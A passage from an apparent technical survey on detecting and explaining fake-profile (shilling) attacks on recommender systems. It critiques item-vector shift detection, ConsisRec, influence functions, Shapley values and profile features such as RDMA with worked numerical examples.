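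| Honest ratings | One fake 5 | Five fake 5s | Twenty fake 5s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.095 | 0.400 | 1.000 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.049 | 0.182 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Vectors with more than one number can represent differences in taste, which an attacker can exploit. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Evaluating Impact of User-Cluster Targeted Attacks in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* (2023), starts from the observation that users tend to fall into a few clusters of people with similar preferences. An attacker can target one cluster by giving fake profiles the filler ratings typical of its members.

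Earlier ratings protect an item against this, but the companion paper shows that only true ratings from the targeted cluster are guaranteed to. Suppose fantasy readers have the vector (1, 0) and cookbook readers have (0, 1). A book has 20 ratings from fantasy readers, averaging 3, and 2,000 from cookbook readers. Without the penalty, $A$ is a table with 20 and 2,000 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If five fake fantasy readers rate the book 5, its first coordinate rises by 0.4, the same as if no cookbook reader had rated it. A site therefore can't tell from the total of 2,020 ratings how well the book is protected when Eve targets fantasy readers.

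### Using the shift to reject ratings

Shams and Leith set the threshold at 0.07. Their rule detects an attack only if the new ratings move the item's vector away from the reference cluster. An attack that moved the vector closer would go undetected, so the choice of cluster is important. Another operator couldn't simply reuse 0.07, because the typical size of a movement depends on the length of the vectors, the strength of the penalty and the spread of the clusters.

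The main advantage of this method is that it measures something close to the harm itself. Many detectors check whether a profile looks odd, so an attacker can defeat them with better filler ratings. Those ratings don't hide a movement in the item's vector, because that movement is how the attack changes recommendations. Giving the item lower ratings doesn't hide it either. If Eve's accounts gave her book a 4 instead of a 5, she would need 14 accounts to raise its mean by the same 0.4, and the check would detect the same shift.

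Spreading the fake ratings over time is a more promising way to evade detection. In the one-number example, suppose a rule rejects any block of ratings that moves the book's vector by more than 0.1. Five fake ratings in one block move it by 0.4, so the rule rejects them. If they arrive in five separate blocks and the site refits the vector after each, it moves by 0.095, 0.087, 0.079, 0.072 and 0.067. The rule accepts all five blocks, and the book ends up at the same 3.4. The operator could compare each new vector with the one from a month ago instead of the latest one. This would catch the slow attack, but it would also flag more books that had slowly become popular for honest reasons.

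Honest ratings in the same block create a different problem. If 15 genuine readers with an average rating of 3 arrive together with Eve's five accounts, the block moves the book by only 0.25. Rejecting the block also discards 15 honest ratings to remove five fake ones. Smaller blocks would lose fewer honest ratings but make it easier to spread an attack across blocks.

### Tests on MovieLens and Netflix

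Shams and Leith tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and found that an item needs about 20 to 25 true ratings per cluster before the check is usable. The reason is fairly clear from the update formula. If a book has five earlier ratings with a mean of 3, a single honest 5 raises the mean by 0.33, more than three times as much as if it had 20. When one honest rating has that much influence, a threshold strict enough to catch attackers will also flag honest users who love the book.

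This requirement is a serious limitation. If a site divides its users into eight clusters and needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each, an item needs 160 to 200 in total, and many products never receive that many. Lam and Riedl found that films with few ratings were the easiest to push, so the check becomes available only after an item's most vulnerable period. The early ratings also have to be genuine. If an author adds fake profiles on the day her book comes out, the site will measure later ratings against the fake ones, and honest readers who disagree with them could look anomalous.

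The method also misses attacks below 1%, and Alohali's attack worked against SVD with fake profiles numbering only about 0.2% of users. Some missed attacks may do little damage, because a small movement of the item's vector changes its predicted ratings only slightly. But a slight change can push an item into users' top ten if it was already just outside.

Shams and Leith compare the method's detection rates with those of two baselines. PCA detection identifies users whose ratings fit unusually into the main patterns of variation in the data. Prediction-error detection flags ratings that are far from the model's predictions, so it uses only the last factor of the update formula, the gap between given and predicted ratings. A fake 5 on a book with a predicted rating of 3 has the same gap of 2 whether the book has 20 earlier ratings or 2,000, but the shift it causes falls from 0.095 to 0.001.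 Unlike prediction-error detection, the item-vector method can therefore ignore a surprising rating that has little effect.

This comparison isn't enough to rank the three methods, because Shams and Leith give false-alarm rates only for their own. Any detector can raise its detection rate by flagging more people, so comparing detection rates requires the false-alarm rates at the same settings. They also measured false alarms on simulated ratings from genuine users. Real ratings arrive in bursts after a prize, a sale or a film adaptation, and the people in a burst often share both a taste and an opinion. Simulated readers who rate independently would produce fewer large shifts. The most useful missing test would replay real ratings in the order they arrived and count how many honest blocks the threshold would have rejected.

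### What the item shift explains

Whether this counts as an explanation depends on what the operator does with the formula. The length of the shift, on its own, is an anomaly score for a block. But the same update can also be written as a sum with one term for each new rating:

$$\tilde V - V = \sum_{j} \bigl(A + XX^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}x_j\,\bigl(y_j - x_j^{\top}V\bigr)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of new rater $j$ and $y_j$ is that rater's rating. In the book example, each fake 5 contributes 2/25 = 0.08, and the five contributions add up to the whole shift of 0.4, whereas the effects of removing the ratings one at a time added up to only 0.33. An operator can therefore trace a suspicious item's shift to a list of accounts and see how much each contributed. The Shapley values for the headphones could not provide this breakdown.

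This breakdown is also faithful to the recommender because it follows from the equation that sets the item's vector, without sampling or a separate model to imitate the recommender. Its accuracy depends on the assumption that users' vectors stay fixed, which would not hold under full retraining. The assumption is reasonable for a single item, given the conclusion in Shams's thesis that the item's vector accounts for most of the effect.

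It still gives no reason that Alice would recognise, because the coordinates of a latent vector have no names and a movement from (2.0, 1.0) to (3.0, 1.5) means nothing to a reader. The operator can multiply the movement by a cluster's vector and report that the predicted rating for readers like Alice rose by 1.25 stars, and that three accounts caused most of the rise. This is useful to an investigator but, like the explanations in the earlier examples, it doesn't establish that the three accounts are fake.

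### How ConsisRec measures unstable users

Mo, Chen and colleagues at Waseda University in Tokyo approach the problem from the users' side. ConsisRec, which they describe in *Robust Recommendation against Shilling Attacks via List Consistency and Counterfactual Neighbor Analysis* (2026), doesn't delete or flag anybody. It takes the output of an existing recommender and reorders it, with less influence for users and items whose vectors seem unstable. It works as follows:

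1. The existing recommender produces 40 candidate items for each user.
2. ConsisRec builds a graph that links each user to those 40 items. The links represent recommendations, not ratings.
3. Each user's vector becomes a weighted sum of the vectors of the linked items, and each item's vector becomes a weighted sum of the vectors of the linked users. ConsisRec repeats this three times and averages the results with the starting vectors.
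4. It hides a random 30% of the links, recalculates all the vectors, and measures how far each one has moved. It does this three times with different random links.
5. Vectors that moved a long way raise the risk score of their user or item, and a higher risk score reduces that user's or item's weight in the sums.
6. ConsisRec multiplies the user and item vectors to score the 40 candidates and recommends the best 20.

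The first half of the method is based on the idea that people with similar tastes should receive similar lists, so a recommendation with little support among similar users is suspect. This probably works best against an attack that has only partly succeeded. If Eve gets her book into the candidate lists of most fantasy readers, it will look well supported.

The second half assumes that genuine users have stable vectors. For user $u$, the sensitivity is the average distance between the vector on the full graph, $e_u$, and the vector after masking number $s$, $e_{u,s}$:

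$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl\lVert e_u - e_{u,s}\bigr\rVert_2$$

The number of maskings, $S$, is 3. The risk score starts at zero and moves gradually towards the sensitivity:

$$r_u \leftarrow \alpha\, r_u + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_u$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, each update moves the risk score a tenth of the way toward the latest sensitivity, so one unlucky choice of hidden links has little effect. If the sensitivity stayed the same, the risk score would reach about 65% of that value after ten updates. Items get sensitivities and risk scores in the same way.

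A user's vector is less stable when the candidates differ more from one another, as a simplified case with plain averages and four links per user shows. Ana's four candidates have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2), which average (0.9, 0.1). Hiding any one of them moves her vector by about 0.05. Ben's candidates are two fantasy novels at (1, 0) and two cookbooks at (0, 1), which average (0.5, 0.5). Hiding any one of them moves his vector by about 0.24, roughly five times as far. Ben might be a fake account that combines a target with unrelated filler items, or a real user who likes both fantasy novels and cooking.

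The sensitivity is also a flawed measure of instability, because ConsisRec doesn't divide the distance by the length of the vector. If every number in Ana's vector were twice as large, both before and after masking, her sensitivity would double, but her recommendations would stay in the same order because all her scores would double too.

### The weight formula

Mo and colleagues convert the risk score to a weight with the formula

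$$\gamma_u = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \sigma(\beta r_u)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and set $\beta$ to 0.7. They describe the weight as running from 0 to 1, where 1 means a fully trusted neighbour. The printed formula can't produce that. Distances are never negative, so neither is the risk score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ is at least 0.5 for any input of zero or more. The weight therefore starts at 0.5 for a user with no risk at all and falls from there. The maximum with zero has no effect either, because the sigmoid never exceeds 1.

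The formula may contain a misprint, since multiplying the expression by 2 would give a weight of 1 at zero risk. If ConsisRec runs the formula as printed, the neighbours' contribution would shrink to at most a half after one round of summing, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. If the vectors from each round would otherwise have the same length, the starting vector would make up at least 53% of the final average instead of 25%. ConsisRec would then rely less on neighbours for everyone, even on a site with no attack.

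When the distances are small, the formula also gives suspicious users only slightly lower weights than trusted ones. If Ana's and Ben's risk scores reached their sensitivities, her weight would be 0.49 and his 0.46. A weight of 0.1 would require a risk score of about 3.1. The distances depend on the scale of the trained vectors, so the reduction could be larger in practice, but Mo and colleagues don't report the weights of fake and genuine users.

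Even a weight near zero would leave the fake ratings some influence, because ConsisRec trains its vectors on the recorded interactions and its training objective counts each one equally, regardless of the user's risk score. The weights apply only when vectors pass along the graph. A fake account's link to the target may not be in that graph, because recommenders normally leave out items that a user has already rated.

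### Results on one random attack

Mo and colleagues call their experiment preliminary. They used LightGCN, a graph recommender, as the existing system and MovieLens 1M as the dataset, which has 6,040 users, 3,952 films and about a million ratings. They picked five unpopular films at random as targets and added about 60 fake users, 1% of the number of genuine ones. Apart from the targets, the fake users rated random films.

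They used recall and NDCG to measure the accuracy of users' top 20 recommendations. Recall is the share of each user's held-out films that appear in the list, and NDCG gives more credit to those near the top.

| System | Recall | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, no attack | 0.2563 | 0.1996 |
| LightGCN, random attack | 0.2545 | 0.1992 |
| LightGCN with ConsisRec, random attack | 0.2617 | 0.2043 |

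ConsisRec under attack had 2.11% higher recall and 2.35% higher NDCG than LightGCN without an attack. The attack lowered recall by only 0.7%, so most of the improvement must come from something other than undoing the damage. The results are therefore weak evidence for Mo and colleagues' claim that the method suppresses the recommendations that the attack introduced. A reordering step that made ordinary recommendations slightly better would have produced the same results without affecting any fake accounts.

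Accuracy is a poor measure of a push attack, as Lam and Riedl's experiment showed. A direct measure would be how many users see the five target films in their top 20. Mo and colleagues define this measure, which they call target item exposure, but leave it for later work. The omission matters because ConsisRec chooses 20 films from a list of 40, so it can push a target out of the top 20 or raise one from thirtieth place to fifteenth.

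Two more runs would separate the possible causes of the gain. Running ConsisRec on data without an attack would show how much of the gain is ordinary improvement, and running it with all the risk weights fixed at the same value would show whether masking contributes anything beyond the comparison of lists. Mo and colleagues also compare their result with Anti-FakeU, an earlier defence that estimates how likely each user is to be fake, but they take its accuracy figures from its original paper and didn't run the two methods side by side.

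The random attack is also probably the easiest case for a stability score, because random filler ratings give a fake user tastes even less coherent than Ben's. Fake profiles in a segment attack should have vectors close to those of the group they imitate, and candidate lists as coherent as those of real fans. ConsisRec could easily give these profiles more weight than a genuine user with mixed tastes.

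### Genuine users with unstable vectors

Other researchers use very similar scores but assume that unstable users are genuine. *Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaKG, a recommender that combines users' interactions with a database of facts about the items. AdaKG applies small adversarial changes to the model and measures how far each user's or item's vector moves. A large movement means that the interactions alone are an unreliable guide to that user's preferences, so AdaKG gives more weight to the facts about items. This is meant to improve recommendations for unstable users, whereas ConsisRec would treat them as less trustworthy.

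Park and colleagues point out that the number of interactions isn't enough to predict instability. Someone with hundreds of purchases can have an unstable vector if the purchases don't fit together. In ConsisRec, the effect of a short history is particularly hard to predict. Every user has 40 links in the graph, whether they rated five films or five hundred, so a new user doesn't lose a larger share of links to the masking. The vector would be unstable if the recommender has so little data on that user that its 40 candidates are unrelated. But the recommender may instead fall back on best-sellers that go well together, which would make the vector stable. Mo and colleagues don't break down sensitivity by length of history, so their experiment doesn't show which happens more often.

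Items are more prone to this problem because the number of links per item varies. A film that appears in only two candidate lists has a 9% chance of losing both links in a masking and a 49% chance of losing neither, so its vector may change greatly from one masking to the next. A film in 2,000 lists will lose about 30% of its links each time. ConsisRec may therefore assign high risk to obscure films that nobody is promoting.

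*SAGMAN* (2024), a method for finding the unstable parts of graph neural networks, provides some evidence from the same MovieLens data. It sorted users of the PinSage recommender into stable and unstable groups. The researchers connected each selected user to between one and five random new films and compared the top ten recommendations before and after. The average Jaccard similarity of the lists was between 0.83 and 0.88 for stable users and between 0.78 and 0.83 for unstable ones. The groups differed even though the test used no fake profiles. The gap was small and irregular, at 0.063 with one new film, 0.013 with three and 0.068 with five, so stability doesn't divide these users into two clear types.

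A user's recommendations can change even when only someone else's data changes. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) deleted, added or replaced one interaction of one user and retrained four recommenders that predict a user's next choice. They kept all random settings the same, so only the data could cause a difference. The full rankings changed drastically for all users, while accuracy hardly changed. For one model, a measure of how high the correct next item ranked went from 0.8250 to 0.8241. When Oh and colleagues chose the interaction to cause as much disruption as possible, the recommendations changed most for the users the system already served worst.

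The three studies used different models from ConsisRec, and none measured a false-alarm rate for fake accounts. Still, their results make it unlikely that instability is rare among genuine users. The MovieLens experiment had about 60 fake users among 6,100. If ConsisRec assigned high risk to the least stable tenth of users, and that group included all 60 fakes, about 550 of its 610 members would still be genuine. Reducing the weight of these genuine users is much less harmful than closing their accounts, but the recommender would learn less from people with unusual combinations of interests and so make worse recommendations for similar people.

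### Why neighbour masking explains less

Mo and colleagues call their masking counterfactual because it compares the real graph with one that is missing some links. But ConsisRec hides links at random, doesn't search for the smallest change that would alter a recommendation, and keeps only the average distance. Its risk score is therefore an anomaly score. A moderator who asked why Ben's weight was low would learn that his vector is unstable, but not which items make it unstable.

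Recording which links were hidden would help somewhat, but three maskings are far too few to isolate one link. Each link is either hidden or visible in each masking, which gives eight possible patterns, so on average five of Ben's 40 links would share each pattern. With more maskings, the operator could identify the candidates that pull his vector in different directions and tell a moderator that his list mixes fantasy novels with cookbooks. The moderator could understand and check that reason, but it would explain Ben's instability and not the prominence of Eve's book, because the links in ConsisRec's graph lead from users to recommended items and not to the ratings that got those items recommended.

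## Tracing a recommendation back to the ratings behind it

Training-data attribution traces the appearance of Eve's book on Alice's list back to the ratings that put it there. ConsisRec's graph leaves those ratings out. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change without one rating. Data Shapley averages a rating's effect over every possible subset of the other ratings. A counterfactual removal set is a small group of ratings whose deletion changes the recommendation.

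Researchers have tested these methods mostly on random errors, and in one case on poisoned images. A brief search turned up no experiment that used any of them to find fake profiles in a recommender.

### Estimating the effect of one rating

Retraining the model without each rating in turn would take a million retrainings for a million ratings. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, estimate the result from a model that has already finished training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to compute them for large machine-learning models, and Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, adapted them to recommenders. If $g$ is a predicted rating, removing the training example $z$ changes it by roughly

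$$\Delta g \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta g(\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained model's parameters, $L(z,\hat\theta)$ is its error on $z$, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The last factor, the gradient of the error, measures how hard $z$ pulls on the parameters. A rating that the model already predicts perfectly exerts no pull. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error, and it measures how strongly the whole data set resists a change in the parameters. The first gradient converts the change in the parameters into a change in the prediction.

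In the book example, the only parameter is the book's mean, and using half the squared error as the training error makes the Hessian 1. The gradient for a fake 5 is 3.4 - 5 = -1.6. With 25 ratings, the formula gives a predicted change of -1.6/25 = -0.064. The true change is -0.067, because deleting the rating leaves 24 ratings but the formula divides by 25.

The approximation assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest error and that the error is strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction from a single lowest point. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes the same assumption. Neural networks don't satisfy it, and neither does matrix factorisation when the user and item vectors are learned together. Koh and Liang deal with this by adding a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. On a small image network that hadn't finished training,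 their estimates still correlated at 0.86 with the results of retraining.

Koh and Liang also traced a planted fault back to its source. They trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the data. Three of the remaining four had returned, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. For one of those predictions, the four children's records were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. The model's coefficients were much less useful for finding the source, since 14 of its 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. An investigator of a shilling attack would want a result like this, but all four records were genuine.

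In a second experiment, Koh and Liang did not start from a suspicious prediction. They randomly flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, so that some spam was labeled legitimate and vice versa. They then ranked the emails by how much removing each one would increase the model's error on that same email. A simulated reviewer who worked down this list found the wrong labels faster than one who started with the largest training errors. However, a randomly flipped label usually conflicts with the labels of similar emails, whereas Eve's accounts all agree with one another.

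### Influence in matrix factorisation

A matrix-factorisation model has a latent vector for every user and every item, so its Hessian is very large. On the MovieLens data, the standard way of computing influence took Cheng and colleagues between 167 and 456 seconds for a single prediction, depending on the length of the vectors. But Alice's predicted rating depends only on her vector and the book's, and only the ratings she gave and the ones the book received act directly on those vectors. Their faster method, Fast Influence Analysis (FIA), therefore works with a small Hessian for two vectors and a few hundred ratings, and it took between 1 and 1.6 seconds.

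To check the estimates, Cheng and colleagues took 100 predictions, deleted the rating with the largest estimated influence on each, and retrained the model several times. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on MovieLens. For neural collaborative filtering, where FIA ignores changes in the neural network's own weights, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.92. They didn't test smaller influences because random variation between retrainings would have obscured them. The influence of a single fake rating of a popular film would probably be among those too small to test.

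FIA lists the user's own most influential ratings and, separately, the most influential ratings that other people gave the item. Eve's accounts can appear only in the second list. Cheng and colleagues' example, a predicted rating of 4.04 for *The Lion King*, shows only the user's own ratings, which they consider easier to understand.

An operator can already look up everyone who rated the book, so influence is useful only if it narrows that list. In the earlier example with 20 genuine fantasy readers, 2,000 cookbook readers and five fake fantasy readers, the cookbook readers' ratings have no influence on a fantasy reader's prediction, so the operator could set aside 2,000 of the 2,025 accounts. In real data the groups would overlap and few influences would be exactly zero, but ranking by influence could still save a lot of work when an attack targets one cluster of users.

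FIA also misses part of the attack. Eve's filler ratings place her accounts close to Alice in the model, which gives their ratings of the book more effect on Alice. But FIA assigns the filler ratings no influence, because they are neither Alice's ratings nor ratings of the book. Removing a whole fake profile and retraining would capture the effects of both the filler ratings and the book ratings.

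### Coordinated ratings mask one another

In the first example, removing all five of Eve's ratings lowers the book's mean by 0.4, but the effects of removing each one alone add up to only 0.33, and the influence estimates add up to 0.32. Each fake rating looks less important than it is because the other four still keep the mean high.

The gap widens as Eve adds accounts. The table assumes that each of the 20 honest ratings is a 3.

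| Fake 5s | Remove all the fakes | Remove one fake | Remove one honest 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.095 | -0.095 | +0.005 |
| 5 | -0.400 | -0.067 | +0.017 |
| 20 | -1.000 | -0.026 | +0.026 |
| 40 | -1.333 | -0.011 | +0.023 |

An attack with 40 fake accounts does over three times as much damage as one with five, but each fake rating has only a sixth as much influence, and each honest 3 has twice the influence of a fake 5. Cheng and colleagues rank ratings by the absolute size of their influence, so their list would put the honest readers' ratings first. Ranking by signed influence would help, because only the 5s raise the mean.

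Masking can also reduce each account's individual effect to zero. Suppose a neighbour-based recommender copies the rating of Alice's single nearest neighbour, and two of Eve's accounts match Alice perfectly. If the operator deletes either one, the other takes its place and the prediction stays at 5, but deleting both returns it to 2.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measured how serious this problem is on real data. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of similar or influential training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They added up the estimated influences in each group and compared the total with the actual effect of removing the group and retraining. The totals were usually smaller than the actual effects, but ranking the groups by either measure gave similar results, with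 rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

This is encouraging for an operator who already has several suspicious groups to compare. However, the models were logistic regressions, which satisfy the convexity assumption. Koh and colleagues also built artificial examples in which the estimate had the wrong sign. For identical copies of one training example, they show that the underestimate is worst when little of the remaining data resembles the copies. A new book with few genuine fantasy readers is in this position when Eve targets fantasy readers.

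Recomputing the Hessian without the group gives a more accurate estimate. For a mean, this multiplies the total influence by $n/(n-m)$, where $m$ of the $n$ ratings are fake. With five fakes among 25 ratings, the factor is 1.25, which turns 0.32 into the correct 0.4. The estimate is exact for any model with a squared error and fixed inputs, and Shams and Leith's item-vector update is exact for a block of ratings for the same reason. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) instead adds a second-order term to the approximation.

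All these corrections need someone to propose a group of ratings first. Even 25 ratings form more than 33 million possible groups, so an operator can't try them all. Accounts that were created on the same day or share several unusual ratings would be a sensible place to start.

### Averaging over every selection of ratings

Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to training examples instead of a model's inputs. The formula is the same as before, but $v(S)$ is now computed from a model trained only on the selection $S$. Each rating's value is its marginal contribution, the change in $v$ when it is added to a selection of the other ratings, averaged over such selections. In most applications $v$ is the model's accuracy, but an investigator could use Alice's predicted rating for the book.

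This reduces masking because many selections contain few or none of Eve's other ratings. In the nearest-neighbour example, whichever fake account is added first raises the prediction from 2 to 5, and the other adds nothing. Each is first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5, even though deleting either one alone has no effect.

If a book with no ratings counts as a 3, the Shapley values for the book's mean are 0.268 for each of the five fakes and -0.047 for each honest 3. Summed over all the ratings, they equal the full rise of 0.4. With 20 fakes, the values are 0.134 and -0.084, so a fake rating still stands out, whereas deleting single ratings gave changes of equal size. The advantage disappears with 40 fakes, when the value for an honest 3 (-0.083) is slightly larger in magnitude than the value for a fake 5 (0.075).

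An exact calculation is impractical for anything much larger than this example. With 25 ratings, it needs the result for over 33 million selections, and each extra rating doubles that number. The usual shortcut is to add the ratings in a few random orders and record the change after each addition. With a million ratings, even 100 random orders would require 100 million retrainings.

### Shapley values for noisy interactions

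Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Value-driven Data Pruning for Recommender Systems*, estimate Shapley values without the retraining. They train a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that reconstructs a user's full list of items from an incomplete copy. Because this network can already handle missing items, they hide different selections of a user's items and record the average score it gives to the items in that user's history. They train a second network, FastSHAP, to estimate the resulting Shapley values in a single pass. They then delete the interactions with the lowest values and retrain the recommender.

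Unlike Data Shapley, this method hides an item from one user's history after the network has already learned from everyone's data. The score therefore measures how well the item fits with the rest of that user's history, not how much it changed anyone else's recommendations. Eve's rating of her own book could do great harm to Alice and still receive a high score if the book fits well with the fake account's filler items.

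Zhang and colleagues used grocery purchases from Ta Feng and three sets of Amazon reviews. They treated every rating as an interaction, whether it was a 1 or a 5. They then lengthened each real user's history by 20% with items the user had never chosen. These items were random, or came from the most or least popular fifth of the catalogue. The table shows what share of the added items appeared among the interactions with the lowest values, where a random choice would find about 25%. The last column shows how a simpler method, which deletes the interactions with the lowest predicted scores, performed on random items.

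| Dataset | Users | Shapley, random items | Shapley, popular items | Shapley, unpopular items | Low predicted score, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ta Feng | 14,940 | 41% | 21% | 41% | 53% |
| CDs | 21,667 | 47% | 28% | 65% | 65% |
| Games | 8,255 | 48% | 27% | 59% | 60% |
| Movies | 24,277 | 45% | 37% | 60% | 62% |

The Shapley method found less of the random noise than the simpler method on all four datasets, but produced better recommendations after pruning. On the CD data, random noise reduced recall in the top ten from 0.0827 to 0.0735, and pruning raised it to 0.0754, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding noise and improving a model are different goals, since some items that a user never chose may still help with training. Low ratings can also help, since recall fell by 5.3% when they deleted all ratings below 3 from the original CD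 data.

One user's history contained 12 CDs, three of which Zhang and colleagues had added. An investigator who checked the three CDs with the lowest values would have found only one of the added ones. The CD with the lowest value was one that the user had genuinely rated 5.

These experiments tested only noise. Zhang and colleagues spread the additions across real users who had no common purpose, without creating fake profiles or a target item. The weak results for popular items suggest that bandwagon attacks may be hard to detect, because their fake profiles are full of best-sellers. When the noise consisted of popular items, pruning also lowered recall in the top ten on two of the four datasets.

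### Finding a small set whose removal changes the output

A counterfactual removal set can capture the joint effect of several ratings because it tests them together. In *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, Han and Ghosh (2020) define it for a classifier that makes a yes-or-no decision. If $\mathcal{A}(D, x^*)$ is the decision about case $x^*$ after training on data $D$, a forcing set $S$ is one for which

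$$\mathcal{A}(D, x^*) \neq \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S,\, x^*)$$

The aim is to find the smallest such set. Han and Ghosh build it one example at a time:

1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. Find the parameters that fit the data best while giving the opposite decision about $x^*$.
3. Delete the training example whose error rises most between the first version and the second, because it does the most to prevent the opposite decision.
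4. Update both versions and repeat until the opposite decision fits the remaining data about as well as the original one.

To save time, the method approximates the effect of each deletion instead of retraining the model. In a demonstration with 100 data points, it deleted 13 examples using the approximation and 11 using full retraining, so the approximation doesn't always find the smallest set.

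Han and Ghosh also tried the method on a poisoning attack outside recommenders. The attack adds a training image that closely resembles a chosen test image in the network's internal features but has a different label. They used a classifier trained on 500 pictures of dogs and 500 of fish, and attacked five test images. The removal sets became smaller after the attack, as expected if a decision depends heavily on one planted image. In the case they illustrate, the poisoned image came first in the set. They don't report how often the poisoned image came first or how often a clean decision had a small removal set, so the test gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

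A small removal set is probably a poor warning sign for shilling. Suppose again that the site shows only books with a mean of at least 3.2. The smallest removal set contains three ratings with five fakes and 18 with 20 fakes, so a heavier attack makes the set larger. But an obscure book with ten honest ratings, seven 3s and three 4s, drops off the site after two ratings are removed, so an alarm for small sets would flag it before either attack.

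The set's contents are more useful than its size, because deleting the 18 ratings would remove most of the attack and an operator could look for anything else the 18 accounts have in common. But finding the set becomes difficult when the ratings aren't interchangeable. There are about 113 billion ways to choose 18 ratings from 40, and a method that deletes one rating at a time can stall if no single deletion has an effect, as with Alice's two perfect matches. Han and Ghosh's comparison with a forced opposite decision may avoid some of these stalls, but they tested it only on classifiers.

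Counterfactual methods designed for recommenders often search the user's own data, which doesn't include Eve's accounts. For example, LXR, the method in *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024), scores that data. An investigator would need to search the ratings the book received instead.

### An honest 5 has the same influence as a fake 5

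As the first example showed, an honest reader's rating of 5 affects the book's mean as much as one of Eve's. The two ratings also have the same influence estimates and Shapley values. In matrix factorisation, they would have the same effect if the reader's latent vector matched the fake account's, and Eve chooses her filler ratings to produce that match. Better approximations can't distinguish the two ratings, because the Shapley value, for instance, must give equal credit to two examples that make the same contribution to every selection.

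Koh and colleagues found a similar mismatch between influence and quality in a model trained on medical text. A set of simple rules produced its training labels, with each rule labelling many examples. Rules that labelled more examples had more influence on the model's errors, but more accurate rules did not have more influence.

Suppose four of the 20 honest readers gave the book a 5 and the honest average is still 3. The nine most influential ratings in favour of the book would be the five fakes and the four honest 5s, so an operator who deleted all nine would remove four honest ratings. To tell the two groups apart, the operator would need other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened or what else they rated.

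In this example, the operator could have produced the same list by looking up everyone who gave the book a 5. A test of influence should therefore compare it with that simple list. Researchers could add fake profiles to MovieLens, rank all the accounts by their influence on the target film's predictions, and measure the detection and false-alarm rates. Repeating the ranking for genuine hits would show how many enthusiastic fans it flags. The test should also vary the number of fake profiles, because masking makes each one harder to find as the attack grows. It should include segment attacks, where influence has the best chance of outperforming the simple list because it can separate the raters who affect the targeted group from those who don't.

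## Explaining why a detector flagged a profile or group

An operator using influence scores still has to check what else an account has rated. A detector automates that check, and an explanation of its output identifies the statistics or group members that led it to flag a profile or group. Because the detector doesn't use recommendations as input, the explanation would be the same whether the flagged accounts had put a book on thousands of recommendation lists or on none.

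### Features that describe a profile

Williams trained a detector on features that researchers had designed by hand. One of them, rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA), measures how far a profile's ratings are from each item's average and gives more weight to items that few people have rated:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{n_i}$$

$N_u$ is the number of items that user $u$ rated, $\bar r_i$ is the mean rating of item $i$, and $n_i$ is its number of ratings. Suppose one of Eve's five accounts gives her book a 5 and rates three well-known novels close to their averages, while Carla, a genuine reader, rates four well-known novels as she likes.

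| Book | Mean | Ratings | Eve's account | Contribution | Carla | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve's book | 3.4 | 25 | 5 | 0.0640 | | |
| Novel A | 4.2 | 800 | 4 | 0.0003 | 5 | 0.0010 |
| Novel B | 3.6 | 500 | 4 | 0.0008 | 2 | 0.0032 |
| Novel C | 3.1 | 200 | 3 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.0045 |
| Novel D | 3.8 | 250 | | | 3 | 0.0032 |
| RDMA (sum divided by 4) | | | | 0.0164 | | 0.0030 |

Eve's fake account has an RDMA more than five times Carla's, even though Carla's ratings differ more from other readers' ratings, by an average of 1.03 stars against 0.58. Almost all of the fake account's score comes from its rating of Eve's book. But if Carla had given a 5 to a poetry collection with ten ratings and a mean of 3, instead of rating novel D, her RDMA would be 0.052, about three times the fake account's.

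Eve can also lower her score by rating more books. If her account rated another 36 well-known novels close to their averages, its RDMA would fall to about 0.002, below Carla's original score. Williams therefore included a version of RDMA that doesn't divide by the number of items rated. Eve can also add accounts. With 40 of them, her book has 60 ratings and a mean of 4.33, and the contribution of each fake 5 drops from 0.064 to 0.011. In Williams's tests, the detection rate for random, average and bandwagon attacks declined slowly as the attacks grew, probably because the fakes made unusual patterns look more common.

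Another feature is similarity to nearest neighbours, the average correlation between a profile and the $k$ profiles most like it. Eve's accounts are all built the same way, so each has several near-copies, while a real reader usually has only partial matches. Williams used one version with $k = 450$, about half the users in the data, and another with $k = 2$ that gives less weight to neighbours who share few ratings with the profile.

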